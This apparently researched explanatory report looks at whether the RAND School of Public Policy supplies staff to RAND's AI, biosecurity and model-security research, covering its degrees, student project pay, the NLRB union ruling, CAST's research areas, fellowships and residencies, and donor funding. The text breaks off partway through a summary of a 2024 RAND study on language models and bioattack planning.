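# The RAND School of Public Policy (formerly Pardee RAND) and the staffing of RAND's AI and technology security research

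## What is the RAND School, and what AI security research does RAND do?

RAND is a nonprofit policy research organisation headquartered in Santa Monica, California. It was founded in 1948 and works mainly for governments. In the year to September 2025 it took in $556 million, including investment gains, and US federal agencies provided 92 per cent of its American contract and grant revenue, according to RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements*.

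RAND also runs a graduate school, the RAND School of Public Policy. RAND researchers teach there, and its doctoral students earn part of their living by working on RAND projects. Since 2022 RAND has built up a body of research on AI, biosecurity and the security of frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time). The school and the AI researchers share a chief executive, and some people hold posts in both, so the school is an obvious place to look for people who do this work. These links don't establish that the school is a pipeline, meaning a regular route by which its students or graduates come to work on RAND's AI and technology security research. A few people who happened to make that move would not amount to a regular route.

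### The school and its degrees

RAND founded the school in 1970 as the RAND Graduate Institute, one of the first eight graduate programmes in public policy in the United States and the only one at a think tank. It became the RAND Graduate School in 1987. In December 2003 RAND (2003) announced a $10 million gift from Frederick Pardee, who had worked there as an economic analyst from 1957 to 1971 and then grown rich from apartment buildings in Los Angeles. The school's endowment before the gift was $4.3 million. RAND renamed the school the Frederick S. Pardee RAND Graduate School.

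Two years earlier, Pardee had given RAND $5 million for a centre to study trends 35 to 200 years ahead. RAND now lists that centre in the same division as its AI research.

The school kept the Pardee name until 2025, when it became the RAND School of Public Policy. By then it had approval to offer a Master of Technology Policy and to teach all its programmes at a second campus in Arlington, Virginia, just outside Washington. The doctorate still carries Pardee's name and is listed as the "Frederick S. Pardee Ph.D. in Policy Analysis" in the school's *Public Policy Graduate Programs*.

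That doctorate is the school's original degree and was its main purpose for decades. The *Statement of Accreditation Status* from WSCUC, the school's accreditor, dates the M.Phil. in Policy Analysis as a separate degree to 2022, the Master of National Security Policy to 2024 and the Master of Technology Policy to 2025. WSCUC's *RAND School of Public Policy, DC Campus* lists the same degrees for the Arlington site.

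The school now also offers a Master of Policy Analysis, whose starting date is less clear. RAND omitted it from the list of degrees in its April 2026 accounts, which suggests that it is very new. But WSCUC lists a master's in policy analysis that goes back to 1999, which may or may not be the same degree.

Of the five, the Master of Technology Policy is the closest to RAND's AI work. The British Council's listing for the school describes it as a degree on the opportunities and policy implications of emerging technologies in fields such as health care and information science. By that description, it is a general technology policy degree rather than training in how to secure a frontier model. Students can pair it with the national security degree and finish both in as little as 18 months.

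In 2019, before its present AI programme began, RAND announced a redesign of the school. The new design included a "Technologist" stream, meant to bring in computer scientists and software engineers to work on policy.

### How many students?

RAND counted 88 students in 2003. Figures for recent years conflict. *Pardee RAND Graduate School*, a profile on Data USA, which republishes federal statistics, lists 131 students for 2023, all full-time. For 2024, Data USA lists 230 students, 86 full-time and 144 part-time.

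The new national security master's explains some of this, because it took its first students in autumn 2024 and allowed part-time study. But it doesn't explain why the school had 45 fewer full-time students than the year before. The school may have begun to count some existing doctoral students as part-time.

The Princeton Review, which publishes guides to colleges, lists 182 students. WSCUC lists 203 "full-time equivalents", a measure that counts a part-time student as a fraction of a full-time one. That number seems too high for a student body of 230 in which most people study part-time, so the listings probably come from different years. The school probably had about 130 students in 2023 and has had roughly 200 since, with much of the growth in part-time study. RAND describes enlarging the student body as part of the job of Nancy Staudt, dean since 2021.

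Unlike these counts, the numbers of degrees awarded separate doctoral students from master's students, and they are more useful for judging who might staff RAND's research. The school awarded 26 master's degrees and 20 doctorates in 2024. In 2023 it awarded 40 degrees, including 24 master's degrees, leaving 16 doctorates. None of those master's degrees can have come from the national security programme, because its first class had not finished. Many were presumably M.Phil. degrees that doctoral students earned on the way to the Ph.D.

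So the school produces between 16 and 20 new doctors of policy analysis a year. Its total rose from 167 doctorates at the end of 2003 to about 400 by August 2018, or roughly 16 a year. These people work across all of RAND's research subjects. The school sorts its research into seven policy areas, including health, education, justice and defence, and only one has artificial intelligence in its name. Even if every doctoral graduate in that area joined RAND's AI research, it would gain only a few people a year. The new master's degrees could change the numbers, but they are short (nine months for national security policy) and give students much less time on RAND projects than a doctorate does.

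### Matheny and the growth of the AI work

Jason Matheny became RAND's president and chief executive on 5 July 2022. RAND (2022) described him as an economist, technologist and national security expert. He had directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which develops advanced technology for the US intelligence agencies, and then founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Just before joining RAND, he led policy on technology and national security at the White House, according to the *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023) filed with a congressional hearing.

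RAND's *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (August 2022) reported that Matheny arrived with three priorities: to make democracies more competitive, to counter "Truth Decay" (RAND's term for the declining role of facts in public life), and to prevent technological disaster.

RAND pursues that third aim in its Global and Emerging Risks division. RAND's *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director* (2026) lists the division's subjects as AI, biotechnology, climate change and competition between great powers. Besides the work on AI security, the division houses a centre on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence, a China centre and a forecasting initiative. Chorev, a former State Department official, took charge in March 2026. An earlier head, Jim Mitre, was promoted that January to chief research officer, with responsibility for setting priorities for all of RAND's US-based research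 (RAND, 2026).

The division began with two centres, the Meselson Center, which worked on reducing biological risks, and the Technology and Security Policy Center (TASP). TASP studied how AI, biotechnology and other technologies with both civilian and military uses change competition and threats between states. Its founding director, Jeff Alstott, had worked at the National Security Council and the White House science office, both places where Matheny had led technology policy. Alstott was also a professor of policy analysis at RAND, according to SCAI's *Jeff Alstott* (2025), a speaker profile from a Singapore conference on AI.

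TASP seems to have had a good deal of staff turnover, so it would have to keep recruiting. RAND said in a mid-2025 job advert that the centre's alumni had gone on to the National Security Council, Congress, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, among other places. Because the advert was meant to attract applicants, RAND had good reason to pick the best examples.

On 1 October 2025 RAND merged the two centres into the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST). The merger made sense because the two subjects had come to overlap. For example, an AI model that can help someone design a pathogen is a problem for both AI policy and biosecurity.

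### What CAST studies

Sella Nevo, CAST's director, came to RAND from Google, where Nevo led a team that used machine learning for humanitarian problems such as flood forecasting. At RAND, Nevo became known for work on protecting model weights. These are the numbers that encode everything a model has learned, so stealing them is, for most purposes, the same as stealing the model.

RAND divides the centre's research into eight areas. One of them, AI security, covers how to protect frontier systems from theft and attack, and what attackers can do with AI. In RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), Nevo singled out one study as especially important. It contains recommendations to the US government and frontier AI companies on how to build data centres that could withstand attacks by the most capable states. These states can spend billions of dollars and combine hacking with physical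 break-ins and recruited insiders, so the work requires people who know about far more than software.

A second area is the overlap of AI and biology, where CAST runs Canary, a joint initiative with METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. Nevo said that the models "couldn't really do much" when the evaluations began about three years earlier. By July 2026, with no human involved at any step, they could design a range of potentially worrying products and have them made in cloud laboratories, which run experiments on instructions sent remotely.

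RAND has also studied narrower AI tools for biology. With the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, its researchers surveyed more than 1,100 publicly available tools from 76 countries and chose 57 at the frontier for close study. They put 13 of those in the highest category of concern.

Bioresilience research, the defensive side of the same subject, covers how to detect an outbreak early, contain it and keep essential workers safe. One RAND team analyzed three catastrophic scenarios, including a pathogen that spreads widely before anyone has symptoms, and estimated the cost of respirators, air cleaning and detection networks for each. A separate area of research covers mirror biology, a form of life that does not yet exist and whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary organisms. Such life might endanger people, animals and plants.

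Two more areas, compute and energy, cover the resources AI runs on. The compute researchers estimate how much processing power frontier AI needs and study how governments could use control over it as a policy tool. The energy researchers study where the electricity will come from. One RAND team identified 66 barriers to expanding the US grid and estimated that its proposals could free between 92 and 297 gigawatts of capacity by 2030. Researchers in the technology policy and governance area draft legal and policy options and look for faults in them, which is closer to what a policy school traditionally teaches.

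The eighth area is directly relevant to staffing. CAST is developing "AI analysts", systems meant to do the centre's own research at machine speed and scale. If they work, CAST may need fewer junior researchers for the routine parts of a project, which students often do. Or it may take on more projects and need just as many people to direct and check the systems. It is too early to tell which.

The number of people who do this work is not public. The centre's staff listing, *Staff*, includes eight leaders but gives no total. The best clue is a RAND job advert for someone to lead the AI security portfolio and run two research teams with more than 15 researchers. The centre has several portfolios, so its whole staff must be a good deal larger. The listing gives a post at the school for only one of the eight leaders, Henry Willis. He is a professor of policy analysis there and heads the centre's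 work on biorisk and resilience.

### What the school is for, according to the people who run it

Matheny called the school "a direct extension of RAND's mission to tackle the world's toughest problems" in June 2024, when it opened its Washington-area campus and launched the national security master's (RAND, 2024). He presented the new campus, "steps from the Pentagon", as a continuation of RAND's long record in national security research. He did not mention AI or training people for RAND's own staff in the statement.

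In the same announcement, Staudt said that graduates go on to top posts in government, business and universities. Two years later, in an interview with RAND (2026), the dean called the school "singular" because it is part of a research organisation, so students learn from people who work on current policy problems. On AI, Staudt said that some faculty use it in class and that the school wants students to use it well without relying on it for everything. These statements describe a professional school whose graduates take jobs elsewhere, and alone they give no reason to think of it as a source of staff for CAST.

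CAST says on its web page that it draws on researchers from all over RAND "as well as students at the RAND School of Public Policy", but does not say how many.

Open Philanthropy made a $10.5 million gift, as part of its work on the risks of advanced AI, for RAND's chief executive, Matheny, to spend at his discretion. He spent some of it on the school and some on a separate technology policy training programme.

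## How do students get onto RAND projects?

Students mostly get onto RAND projects by finding the work themselves, and RAND pays them for the hours they work. Much of the public information about this system comes from a dispute over whether the students could form a union. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that oversees union elections at private employers, looked closely at how RAND paid the students to decide whether they were employees. Thelen, Stanevich and Harriger summarised the evidence in *NLRB Reaffirms that Graduate Students Are Statutory Employees under NLRA*, written for Littler, a law firm that represents employers.

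### Finding a project and getting paid

Ph.D. and M.Phil. students work at RAND as assistant policy researchers. RAND lists one student, for example, as both an assistant policy researcher and a Ph.D. candidate. The title seems to rank just below RAND's ordinary career ladder, which runs from associate to full to senior researcher. According to RAND, full researchers lead project teams, so a student who wants to join a project usually has to convince one of them.

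Students find projects through an internal labour market. They choose which projects to pursue, and project leaders decide whom to take on. RAND's permanent researchers also choose their own projects, so students may compete with much more experienced people for the same hours. But a student's time is presumably cheaper, which matters to a project leader on a tight budget.

Students on a project log their hours in RAND's timekeeping system and give each entry a code, much as research staff do. Their pay for this work is the student research fellowship. RAND tells students in its handbook that the fellowship is "not a grant" and that it comes with a work requirement. Thelen and colleagues explain that RAND pays for the exact number of hours worked. Students who work fewer hours than the fellowship requires owe RAND money, and those who work more keep the extra pay.

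Students therefore bear some of the cost when a project starts late or runs out of money. A student who wants to work on AI security can wait for the right project but may then owe RAND money for hours not worked, so it is safer to take whatever work is available.

### What a year might look like

In 2024 the Pardee RAND Graduate School was looking for about 10 to 20 new Ph.D. students a year, according to its recruitment listing, *Ph.D. Graduate Student in Policy Analysis*. Students could earn $30,000 or more a year by working on projects of their choice. The school's scholarships and fellowships together covered tuition and left a stipend to live on.

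The Pardee RAND Graduate School's *Master's Degree Graduate Student in Policy Analysis* said M.Phil. students could also earn more than $30,000 a year over the 21-month degree to offset much of their tuition. ResearchTweet's *MPhil in Policy Analysis at Pardee RAND Graduate School*, a third-party listing, gives the project work as 150 days over the whole degree and lists scholarships of up to $25,000.

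An M.Phil. student who splits the 150 days evenly over two academic years works 75 days a year, or about a day and a half a week. If $30,000 pays for those 75 days, each day is worth $400, though the true rate may be different because neither listing ties the $30,000 to a number of days. At that rate, a student who spends, for example, 45 days on a biosecurity project and 20 days on a study of hospital costs is ten days short and owes RAND about $4,000. If the student also works 15 days on a third project in the spring, the student finishes five days over and keeps an extra $2,000.

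RAND may also have changed the terms since 2024. ResearchTweet lists an application deadline of 5 December 2026 and still advertises more than $30,000. But it uses the school's old name, so someone may have updated only the date.

According to an undated RAND page, also from before the name change, the school took in about 30 students a year. It chose them from 150 full applications, after more than 1,500 people had submitted a shorter pre-application. The figure of 30 may include M.Phil. students, which would explain why it is higher than the 10 to 20 in the Ph.D. listing.

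### The union vote

In June 2023, a National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) official approved a union election among the students (Brill, 2023, *Rand Grad School Students Can Unionize, NLRB Official Says*). The students voted 51 to 26 to form a union within the United Auto Workers (UAW), which also represents many graduate students. The UAW announced the result on 27 July.

Of the 121 students in the bargaining unit, the group the union would represent, 77 voted on whether to unionize. The 51 who voted yes made up 66 per cent of the votes cast and 42 per cent of the unit. UAW Region 6's *Graduate Student Researchers at the RAND Corp. Vote to Unionize* incorrectly gives 66 per cent as the share of the whole unit.

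The school had about 130 students in 2023, so nearly all of them must have been doing paid project work. If each worked 75 days a year, as in the M.Phil. example, they worked about 9,000 days in total, equivalent to roughly 40 full-time researchers spread across every subject RAND studies. The total could be higher, since Ph.D. students may well work more than M.Phil. students.

The union named social welfare, health care, education and military research among the students' fields. It did not mention AI, but its list was not complete, and RAND's AI programme was still new.

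### Why the Board rejected RAND's arguments

RAND asked the Board to review the official's decision. It argued that the students were not employees and that, if they were, they belonged in one unit with RAND's research staff. The Board denied the request on 9 August 2024, with no recorded dissent from the three members who took part (NLRB, 2024).

Whether the students were employees depended on a 2016 case about Columbia University, in which the Board decided that students are employees if a university directs their work and pays them for it. RAND said that it did not necessarily direct its students' work and got no significant material benefit from it. The Board disagreed because RAND paid the students for work on its own research projects. The timekeeping system, the handbook and the rule about owed hours all supported that view. Students also got academic credit for the work and learned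 from it, but the Board held that someone can be a student and an employee at once.

RAND also compared its students with those in a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) case that the Board had decided a month earlier. RAND argued that in both places government grants paid for the research and students could choose their field and the faculty they worked with. But the MIT students only had to make academic progress and could otherwise pursue their studies as they liked. RAND's students could choose their projects too, but RAND paid them only if they did the work. On the same day as the RAND ruling, the Board let stand a decision that a group of Brown University students were not employees, because their funding was meant to help them finish their degrees.

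The ruling is good evidence that the students do real research work for RAND, but weaker evidence that RAND depends on them, because the legal test does not require the work to be valuable or important. However, the regional director who ordered the election found that students contribute actively to the research behind RAND's analysis for clients. RAND's claim that it gained little from them is also hard to reconcile with its recruitment listings, in which the school told applicants that students work "side-by-side with RAND experts" and have a real impact on policy. RAND had an obvious interest in making both claims, but the director's finding fits the listings better.

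RAND argued for a joint unit, in which the students would have been a small minority among many hundreds of researchers. It had to show that students and staff shared an "overwhelming community of interest", meaning that their jobs were too alike to separate. The Board found that they did not. The students belonged to a separate section of RAND, worked for a different part of the year, and had different supervisors, hourly pay and rights to benefits. Some of their work overlapped with that of the staff, but the Board did not think this was enough, especially if the students' share was less skilled. RAND said that the Board could not consistently call the students employees and also keep them apart from the staff. The Board saw no conflict, since two groups can both work for RAND on different terms.

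This part of the ruling suggests that a typical student is a junior, part-time member of a project team, which fits the title of assistant policy researcher. It does not show what the most experienced doctoral students do, since students generally take on more responsibility over time.

Bargaining over a first contract has been slow. On 28 October 2024 the union accused RAND of bargaining in bad faith and changing terms without agreement. The union later withdrew the charge, and the NLRB's regional office approved the withdrawal on 21 January 2025, according to the agency's *The Rand Corporation, Pardee Rand Graduate School*. The union may have withdrawn the charge because the two sides settled the matter or because it expected to lose. It is unclear whether they have since agreed on a contract. A contract could change the terms of the fellowship, including what happens to students who fall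 short of their hours.

### Do students on the newer master's degrees do paid project work?

The vote took place before the school opened its master's degrees in national security policy and technology policy. These degrees account for much of the school's recent growth, so it matters whether their students also do paid work on RAND projects.

There is little sign that students on the school's other degrees get onto RAND projects. The school advertised the paid fellowship for the Ph.D. and the M.Phil., and ResearchTweet says the M.Phil.'s 150 days of project work set it apart from an ordinary master's in public policy. In a recruitment email for all its degrees, RAND promised "hands-on experience" and generous scholarships. The school also tells applicants that all its programmes "incorporate real-world policy research", but that could describe a class project with a RAND researcher as well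 as a paid job.

These degrees are also probably too short for students to do much paid work, since a full-time student may have only nine months to find a project, learn the subject and contribute. Part-time students have longer, but many probably have jobs elsewhere. So although the school has grown, the number of students available for RAND projects may have barely changed.

### Teachers who also run projects

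Students also meet RAND's researchers in class. Staudt, the dean, described them in the interview with RAND as mentors as well as professors.

This probably helps students find work. A student who takes a course from a project leader can ask about openings, and the leader already has some idea of how good the student is. For doctoral students, the connection can last for years. RAND says projects with its mentors can provide the foundation for a dissertation, so a student who starts on an AI project may have good reason to stay with the subject.

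The clearest example of this link at CAST is Henry Willis, the professor who heads its biorisk work, so students interested in biosecurity have a senior contact there. But it's unclear from his title how much he teaches or whether he hires students.

The link looks weaker for AI security, AI policy and the overlap of AI and biology, because RAND lists no such post for the people who head those areas. More junior CAST researchers may teach at the school, and students can approach project leaders who have never taught them. Still, a student who wants to help protect frontier models from theft may have to make the first contact outside class.

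### Money, clearances and competing subjects

To hire a student, a project leader needs money in the budget to pay for the student's hours. Much of that money comes from the US government, so federal spending cuts since 2025 could leave students competing for fewer hours. Projects with private funding would be less exposed to the cuts.

It is not clear whether this has happened. RAND took in about $12 million more than the $544 million it spent in the year to September 2025. But that income included investment gains, and particular projects could have been cut without it showing in the total for the whole organisation. Under the fellowship rules, a student whose project was cut would have to find other work or risk owing RAND money.

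Other subjects compete for students' time too. In December 2026 the school's home page featured RAND research on hospital billing, housing for veterans and solar panel recycling, along with two studies closer to CAST's interests, on where to put data centres and how to assess high-risk life sciences research. A student with a background in health economics has little reason to choose AI security if there is plenty of work on hospitals.

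Some projects are closed to students who aren't US citizens. In an advert for summer associates, who are graduate students from other universities, RAND said they need US citizenship only if a project's contract requires it or the work needs a security clearance. The same limits very likely apply to RAND School students, because the client and the nature of the work determine them.

They could affect many students, since about a third of the school's students came from outside the United States in 2024. An undated Princeton Review profile lists 33 of 129 students, about a quarter, as "non-resident". The difference may be due to foreign students who were already permanent residents.

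These students can still work on unclassified research, such as a survey of publicly available AI tools for biology. They would probably have to stay out of any project that uses classified information about how foreign states attack computer systems. The share of CAST's work that uses such information is not public. Clearances can also be a problem for Americans, because they often take months. A doctoral student has time to wait, but someone on a nine-month master's may graduate before the clearance comes through.

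## By which routes do people join RAND's AI work, and who pays for them?

People can join RAND's AI work without enrolling at the school. RAND has run a Technology and Security Policy Fellowship since early in its AI programme, advertises fixed-term jobs called residencies, and takes on graduate students from other universities every summer. Some students at the school also hold awards linked to AI.

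The table compares these routes as they stood in 2026. The terms of the Technology and Security Policy Fellowship come from *Fellows, Center on AI, Security, and Technology*, a May 2026 listing on an effective altruism website. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about catastrophic risks from AI. The residency terms come from RAND's *AI Policy Resident* (2026), and most of the summer programme's terms come from Howard University's *Graduate Employer of the Month*.

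| Route | Who may apply | Length | Pay | Number admitted | Tie to the school |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology and Security Policy Fellowship (now the CAST Fellowship) | Undergraduates to mid-career professionals who can get a US or UK security clearance | Usually six months, renewable up to three years | $40,000–$200,000 in the US, plus help with health insurance | Unknown | None |
| Residency at CAST | People with a Ph.D., a master's and three years' experience, or a bachelor's and five years' | Three years, renewable | $110,900–$183,300 a year | Unknown | None |
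| Technology and Security Policy Scholar | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | At least one | The known holder is a Ph.D. student there |
| Hammesfahr Scholarship | Students who excel in AI research | Unknown | Unknown | At least one, in 2024 | The known holder is a Ph.D. student there |
| Summer Associates Program | Mostly doctoral students | 12 weeks | About $15,000 | 14 in 2026, across all of RAND | None; all 14 came from other universities |

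### The Technology and Security Policy Fellowship

RAND has shortened the standard fellowship term. An early version of *Technology and Security Policy Fellows*, on the same effective altruism website, gave it as one year, renewable for up to two more. A later version gives six months, renewable up to the same three-year limit. A shorter first term lets RAND try people out at less cost, but it makes the post riskier for anyone who has to leave a job to take it. The website used AI to write the later listings, so they may be wrong on small points.

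Fellows spend most of their time on the centre's own subjects, with a RAND researcher as mentor, and can spend up to a day a week working for RAND's clients. They therefore start out inside the AI programme, whereas a student at the school has to find an AI project with spare funding and may end up working on something else.

The clearance rule limits applicants to US and UK citizens and people who have lived in Britain for at least a year, which would exclude many of the school's foreign students.

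Students can do AI research at RAND as fellows while earning a degree at a university other than the RAND School. Christian Chung was both a fellow and a Ph.D. student at Princeton in 2025, according to *Christian Chung*, a profile from the Washington think tank CNAS. Chung had already spent more than a decade in the US intelligence agencies. Another fellow, Ashley Lin, was at a much earlier career stage, finishing a bachelor's degree at Georgetown and working towards a master's there, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Ashley Lin*.

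Gaurav Sett went from RAND's AI work into the school. Sett had two computer science degrees from the Georgia Institute of Technology and was a fellow at TASP before starting the Ph.D., according to RAND's *Gaurav Sett*, and now studies frontier AI and national security. The school didn't bring Sett to RAND, though the doctorate may keep Sett there longer. A count of the school's students on AI projects would therefore overstate how many people the school brought to RAND unless it excluded those who were already there.

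### Does it still run?

The Technology and Security Policy Fellowship continued after TASP ended, but it may since have closed to new applicants. RAND renamed it the CAST Fellowship after the merger that created CAST. In June 2026, *RAND Corporation*, an employer profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, still described the fellowship as running, under its old name. In August, RAND's *Site Map* listed the CAST Fellowship among its educational opportunities, separately from the school.

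By late November, however, RAND's *Educational Opportunities* page no longer mentioned the scheme, though it covered the school, the summer programme and fellowships in nuclear security and for military officers. In October, CAST's page invited applications for staff jobs but did not mention fellows. RAND may have ended the scheme, or may be between rounds of applications.

RAND was already advertising the residencies in mid-2025, about a year before the last listings for fellows, so they did not directly replace the fellowship. The residencies are now easier to find than the fellowship.

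### Residencies

In its mid-2025 advert for TASP, RAND offered residents one-year terms, renewable for up to three years, and said the short term would "create the urgency needed to drive ambitious change". Pay ranged from $115,400 to $246,600, depending on experience, and residents had to be able to work at least 20 hours a week. Most of the jobs were on the teams for technology policy and the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence.

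The 2026 residencies have an initial term of three years instead of one, but the top grade, "expert", is gone and the pay ranges for the remaining grades are lower. The maximum for an associate, the lowest grade, fell from $167,300 in 2025 to $152,500 in April 2026. The adverts were for different teams, so this may not be a general pay cut. In January 2026, RAND's *AI Policy Research Resident* advert listed a much wider range, from $88,000 to $211,900.

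RAND asked for less experience in a November 2025 advert for technical researchers, who would model subjects such as the supply of AI chips and the effects of export controls. Applicants needed either a master's degree or a bachelor's degree and one year of work experience. The pay was $88,000 to $145,200. RAND still used TASP's name for this post a month after the merger.

A new Ph.D. graduate of the RAND School would meet the formal requirements for an associate residency, because RAND lists public policy as a relevant field. Someone who leaves with only a master's would usually need three more years of experience, though perhaps not for a technical post like the one in November. But RAND also lists many other fields, including law, physics, philosophy and machine learning, and it gives the school's graduates no preference in any of these adverts. They may have an informal advantage if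 they have already worked with the people who are hiring.

Foreign graduates can apply as well. RAND prefers residents who can get a US clearance but does not insist on it, unlike for fellows.

Residents also start at a higher level than most students. In June 2026 RAND's job advert *AI Policy Research Resident, Associate / Specialist* sought people to lead major pieces of research, including the design and methods, and to help set the centre's agenda. An assistant policy researcher would normally help with someone else's project. The same advert lists more than 75 people at CAST, probably including operations staff.

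### Awards for students at the school

Judging by its name, the title of Technology and Security Policy Scholar may be a student version of the Technology and Security Policy Fellowship. Its one known holder is Aris Richardson, a Ph.D. student who, according to RAND's *Aris Richardson*, researches how countries should deal with the risk of losing control of advanced AI. It is unclear whether the title comes with money, a reserved place on TASP or CAST projects, or neither.

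Shannon Walsh, another Ph.D. student, won the Hammesfahr Scholarship in 2024. RAND's *Shannon Walsh* describes it as an award for students "excelling in AI research". Walsh had worked on public health data at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and her interests in biotechnology and national security would suit CAST. But the scholarship is for AI research in general, which at RAND could mean a study of AI in hospitals.

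Either award could make it easier for a student to keep working on AI instead of taking whatever paid work comes up. But each has only one known holder, so the awards can't account for many of the centre's more than 75 people.

### Summer associates

RAND calls the Summer Associates Program, which takes students from other universities, its "premier staff pipeline program", even though RAND has its own graduate school. According to RAND (2026), the programme has recruited almost 1,700 students from more than 200 graduate programmes since 1960, and many of them now work at RAND.

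Associates work full-time for 12 weeks on a project that already has funding. RAND told applicants for 2026 that master's students could usually apply only if they studied engineering, computing or operations research, and that students graduating before the summer couldn't apply. Thirteen of that year's 14 associates were doctoral students.

The 2026 group was unusually small. According to Howard University's notice, several hundred people apply each year, fewer than one in ten get an offer, and a typical group has 40 to 50 students. Since 1960 the average has been about 25 a year. The size depends on how many projects can afford an associate, so cuts in federal spending may explain the drop.

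RAND placed two of the 14 in the Global and Emerging Risks division, which contains CAST. Demetrius Hernandez was studying computer science at Notre Dame and was interested in drones and other autonomous systems. Sarah Chen was studying psychiatry at Oxford and was interested in wargaming and forecasting. RAND does not link either associate's project to CAST. RAND placed a third associate, Ro Encarnación of the University of Pennsylvania, on a project for the Air Force, though Encarnación studies how to evaluate AI systems.

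The two associates in the division supplied 24 weeks of work in total, about half a year of one person's time. The programme can contribute much to the AI research only if associates return for permanent jobs, and it is unclear how many do.

### Who pays?

Donors pay for much of CAST's research, and RAND says the centre chooses much of it independently. This is unusual at RAND, where a government client normally commissions the work. Across all subjects, RAND received $59.2 million in contributions and $32.2 million from foundations in its 2025 financial year, together about a fifth of the $469.7 million total in RAND's *How We're Funded*.

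Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has been a major donor to RAND's AI work. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In April 2023 it gave RAND $5.5 million, which Matheny used to launch a technology policy training programme and a research fund. The training programme is almost certainly the Technology and Security Policy Fellowship, because Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, lists the gift as *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. Another $2.5 million for the same two purposes followed in April 2024, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)*.

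Two gifts were partly for the school. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists the first, the $10.5 million from October 2023 that Matheny also used for the training programme. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* lists the second, $2.5 million from May 2025. Matheny divided both gifts among several projects, including a China research centre and the research fund. Good Ventures does not give the school's share of the combined $13 million or say whether any of it pays for scholarships.

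Open Philanthropy also paid for research more directly. Matheny put a $6 million gift from August 2024 into TASP, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center*. Another $10 million over three years from September 2025 supports Canary, the project that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, according to the grant notice reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*. Open Philanthropy gave another $14 million for biosecurity, partly to "build the talent pipeline" in that field. That pipeline could include students, but no evidence links the grant to the school.

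These seven gifts total $51 million. RAND has other donors with similar interests, such as Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on AI risk. RAND lists him among people who gave at least $100,000 for a particular purpose in 2025, but does not name the purpose.

Some of this money probably reaches students through their ordinary pay, since a student who works on a donor-funded CAST project is in effect paid partly by donors, even without a special award.

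### The dispute over donors' influence

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) explained in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* that three senators leading work on AI legislation each had one of these fellows. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards the long-term dangers of AI and away from rules that would restrain technology companies sooner. The arrangement was legal because a 1970 law lets nonprofits pay for fellows in government.

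Those congressional fellows were not part of RAND's own scheme. But Open Philanthropy also funds the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places AI specialists in government and in think tanks, including RAND. This gives people another way into RAND's AI work without going through the school. Matheny sat on Horizon's board, according to a letter to him published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024).

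That December, Politico reported that RAND researchers had played a major part in President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers of powerful models to report to the government. It also reported that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* added that Holden Karnofsky, a former chief executive of Open Philanthropy, was married to the president of the AI company Anthropic and had sat on OpenAI's board.

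Matheny had openly acknowledged that RAND helped with the order. A RAND spokesperson said it had only provided initial recommendations for some provisions, but Politico reported that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts. RAND says its research is free of commercial, partisan and ideological bias, whoever pays for it.

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, took up the complaint in September 2024, as the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024) reported. In a letter to Matheny, Cruz pointed out that all six recommendations Alstott, TASP's director, had made to Congress appeared in the order. He also asked RAND to name everyone whom another organisation had paid for work at RAND since January 2021. Much of the letter is a partisan attack on the Biden administration over online speech, and it wrongly calls Open Philanthropy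 the charitable arm of AI companies. It is unclear how RAND answered.

There is good evidence that RAND influenced the order, but much weaker evidence that donors told it what to recommend, because the gifts left the spending to Matheny. He had worked on technology and security long before Open Philanthropy's first gift for this work, and Open Philanthropy cited this experience as a reason for giving. A donor can still gain influence by paying for more people who already share its concerns. CAST's June 2026 advert required applicants to be familiar with the "catastrophic risks" of AI, which would favour such people, although it is also a reasonable requirement for someone who will study those risks.

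President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Open Philanthropy went on giving to RAND.

Little of the criticism concerns the school. Politico's total for 2023 must include the $10.5 million gift, so some of the disputed money went to the school. But the complaints were about policy advice and fellows with outside funding, and Cruz did not mention the school or its students in his letter. His question about outside pay would not normally cover students either, because RAND itself pays them for their project work.

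## What have students and graduates done on RAND's AI, biosecurity and model security research?

Five of RAND's main reports on the dangers of AI and the security of frontier models have 21 authors in total. There is no evidence that any of the 21 was a student or graduate of the RAND School at the time. Several current students work on AI, biosecurity or cybersecurity, and RAND credits some of them with publications, but their work is much harder to trace than the work of RAND's staff.

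Students can be found in the authorship records by looking up each report's authors and the people they thank, or by starting with students who work on these subjects and looking for what they have written. Either way, a person counts as a student or graduate only if a biography, a staff page or the report itself links that person to the school. "None found" means that no such link has turned up, though some authors' education may be unknown.

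### The 2024 reports

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) tested whether large language models could help terrorists plan a biological attack better than the internet alone. The study put 45 researchers into 15 teams, and each team played an attacker in one of four fictional scenarios. Eleven randomly chosen teams could use the internet and one of two language models, while the other four had only the internet. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could work on it for at most 80 hours.

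Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, then scored the plans from 1 to 9 on whether the biology would work and whether the operation would. Mouton and colleagues combined the two scores with a geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. A plan that scores 9 for biology and 1 for operation gets a 3, while an ordinary average would give it a 5. The lower score makes sense because an attack fails if either the biology or the operation fails.

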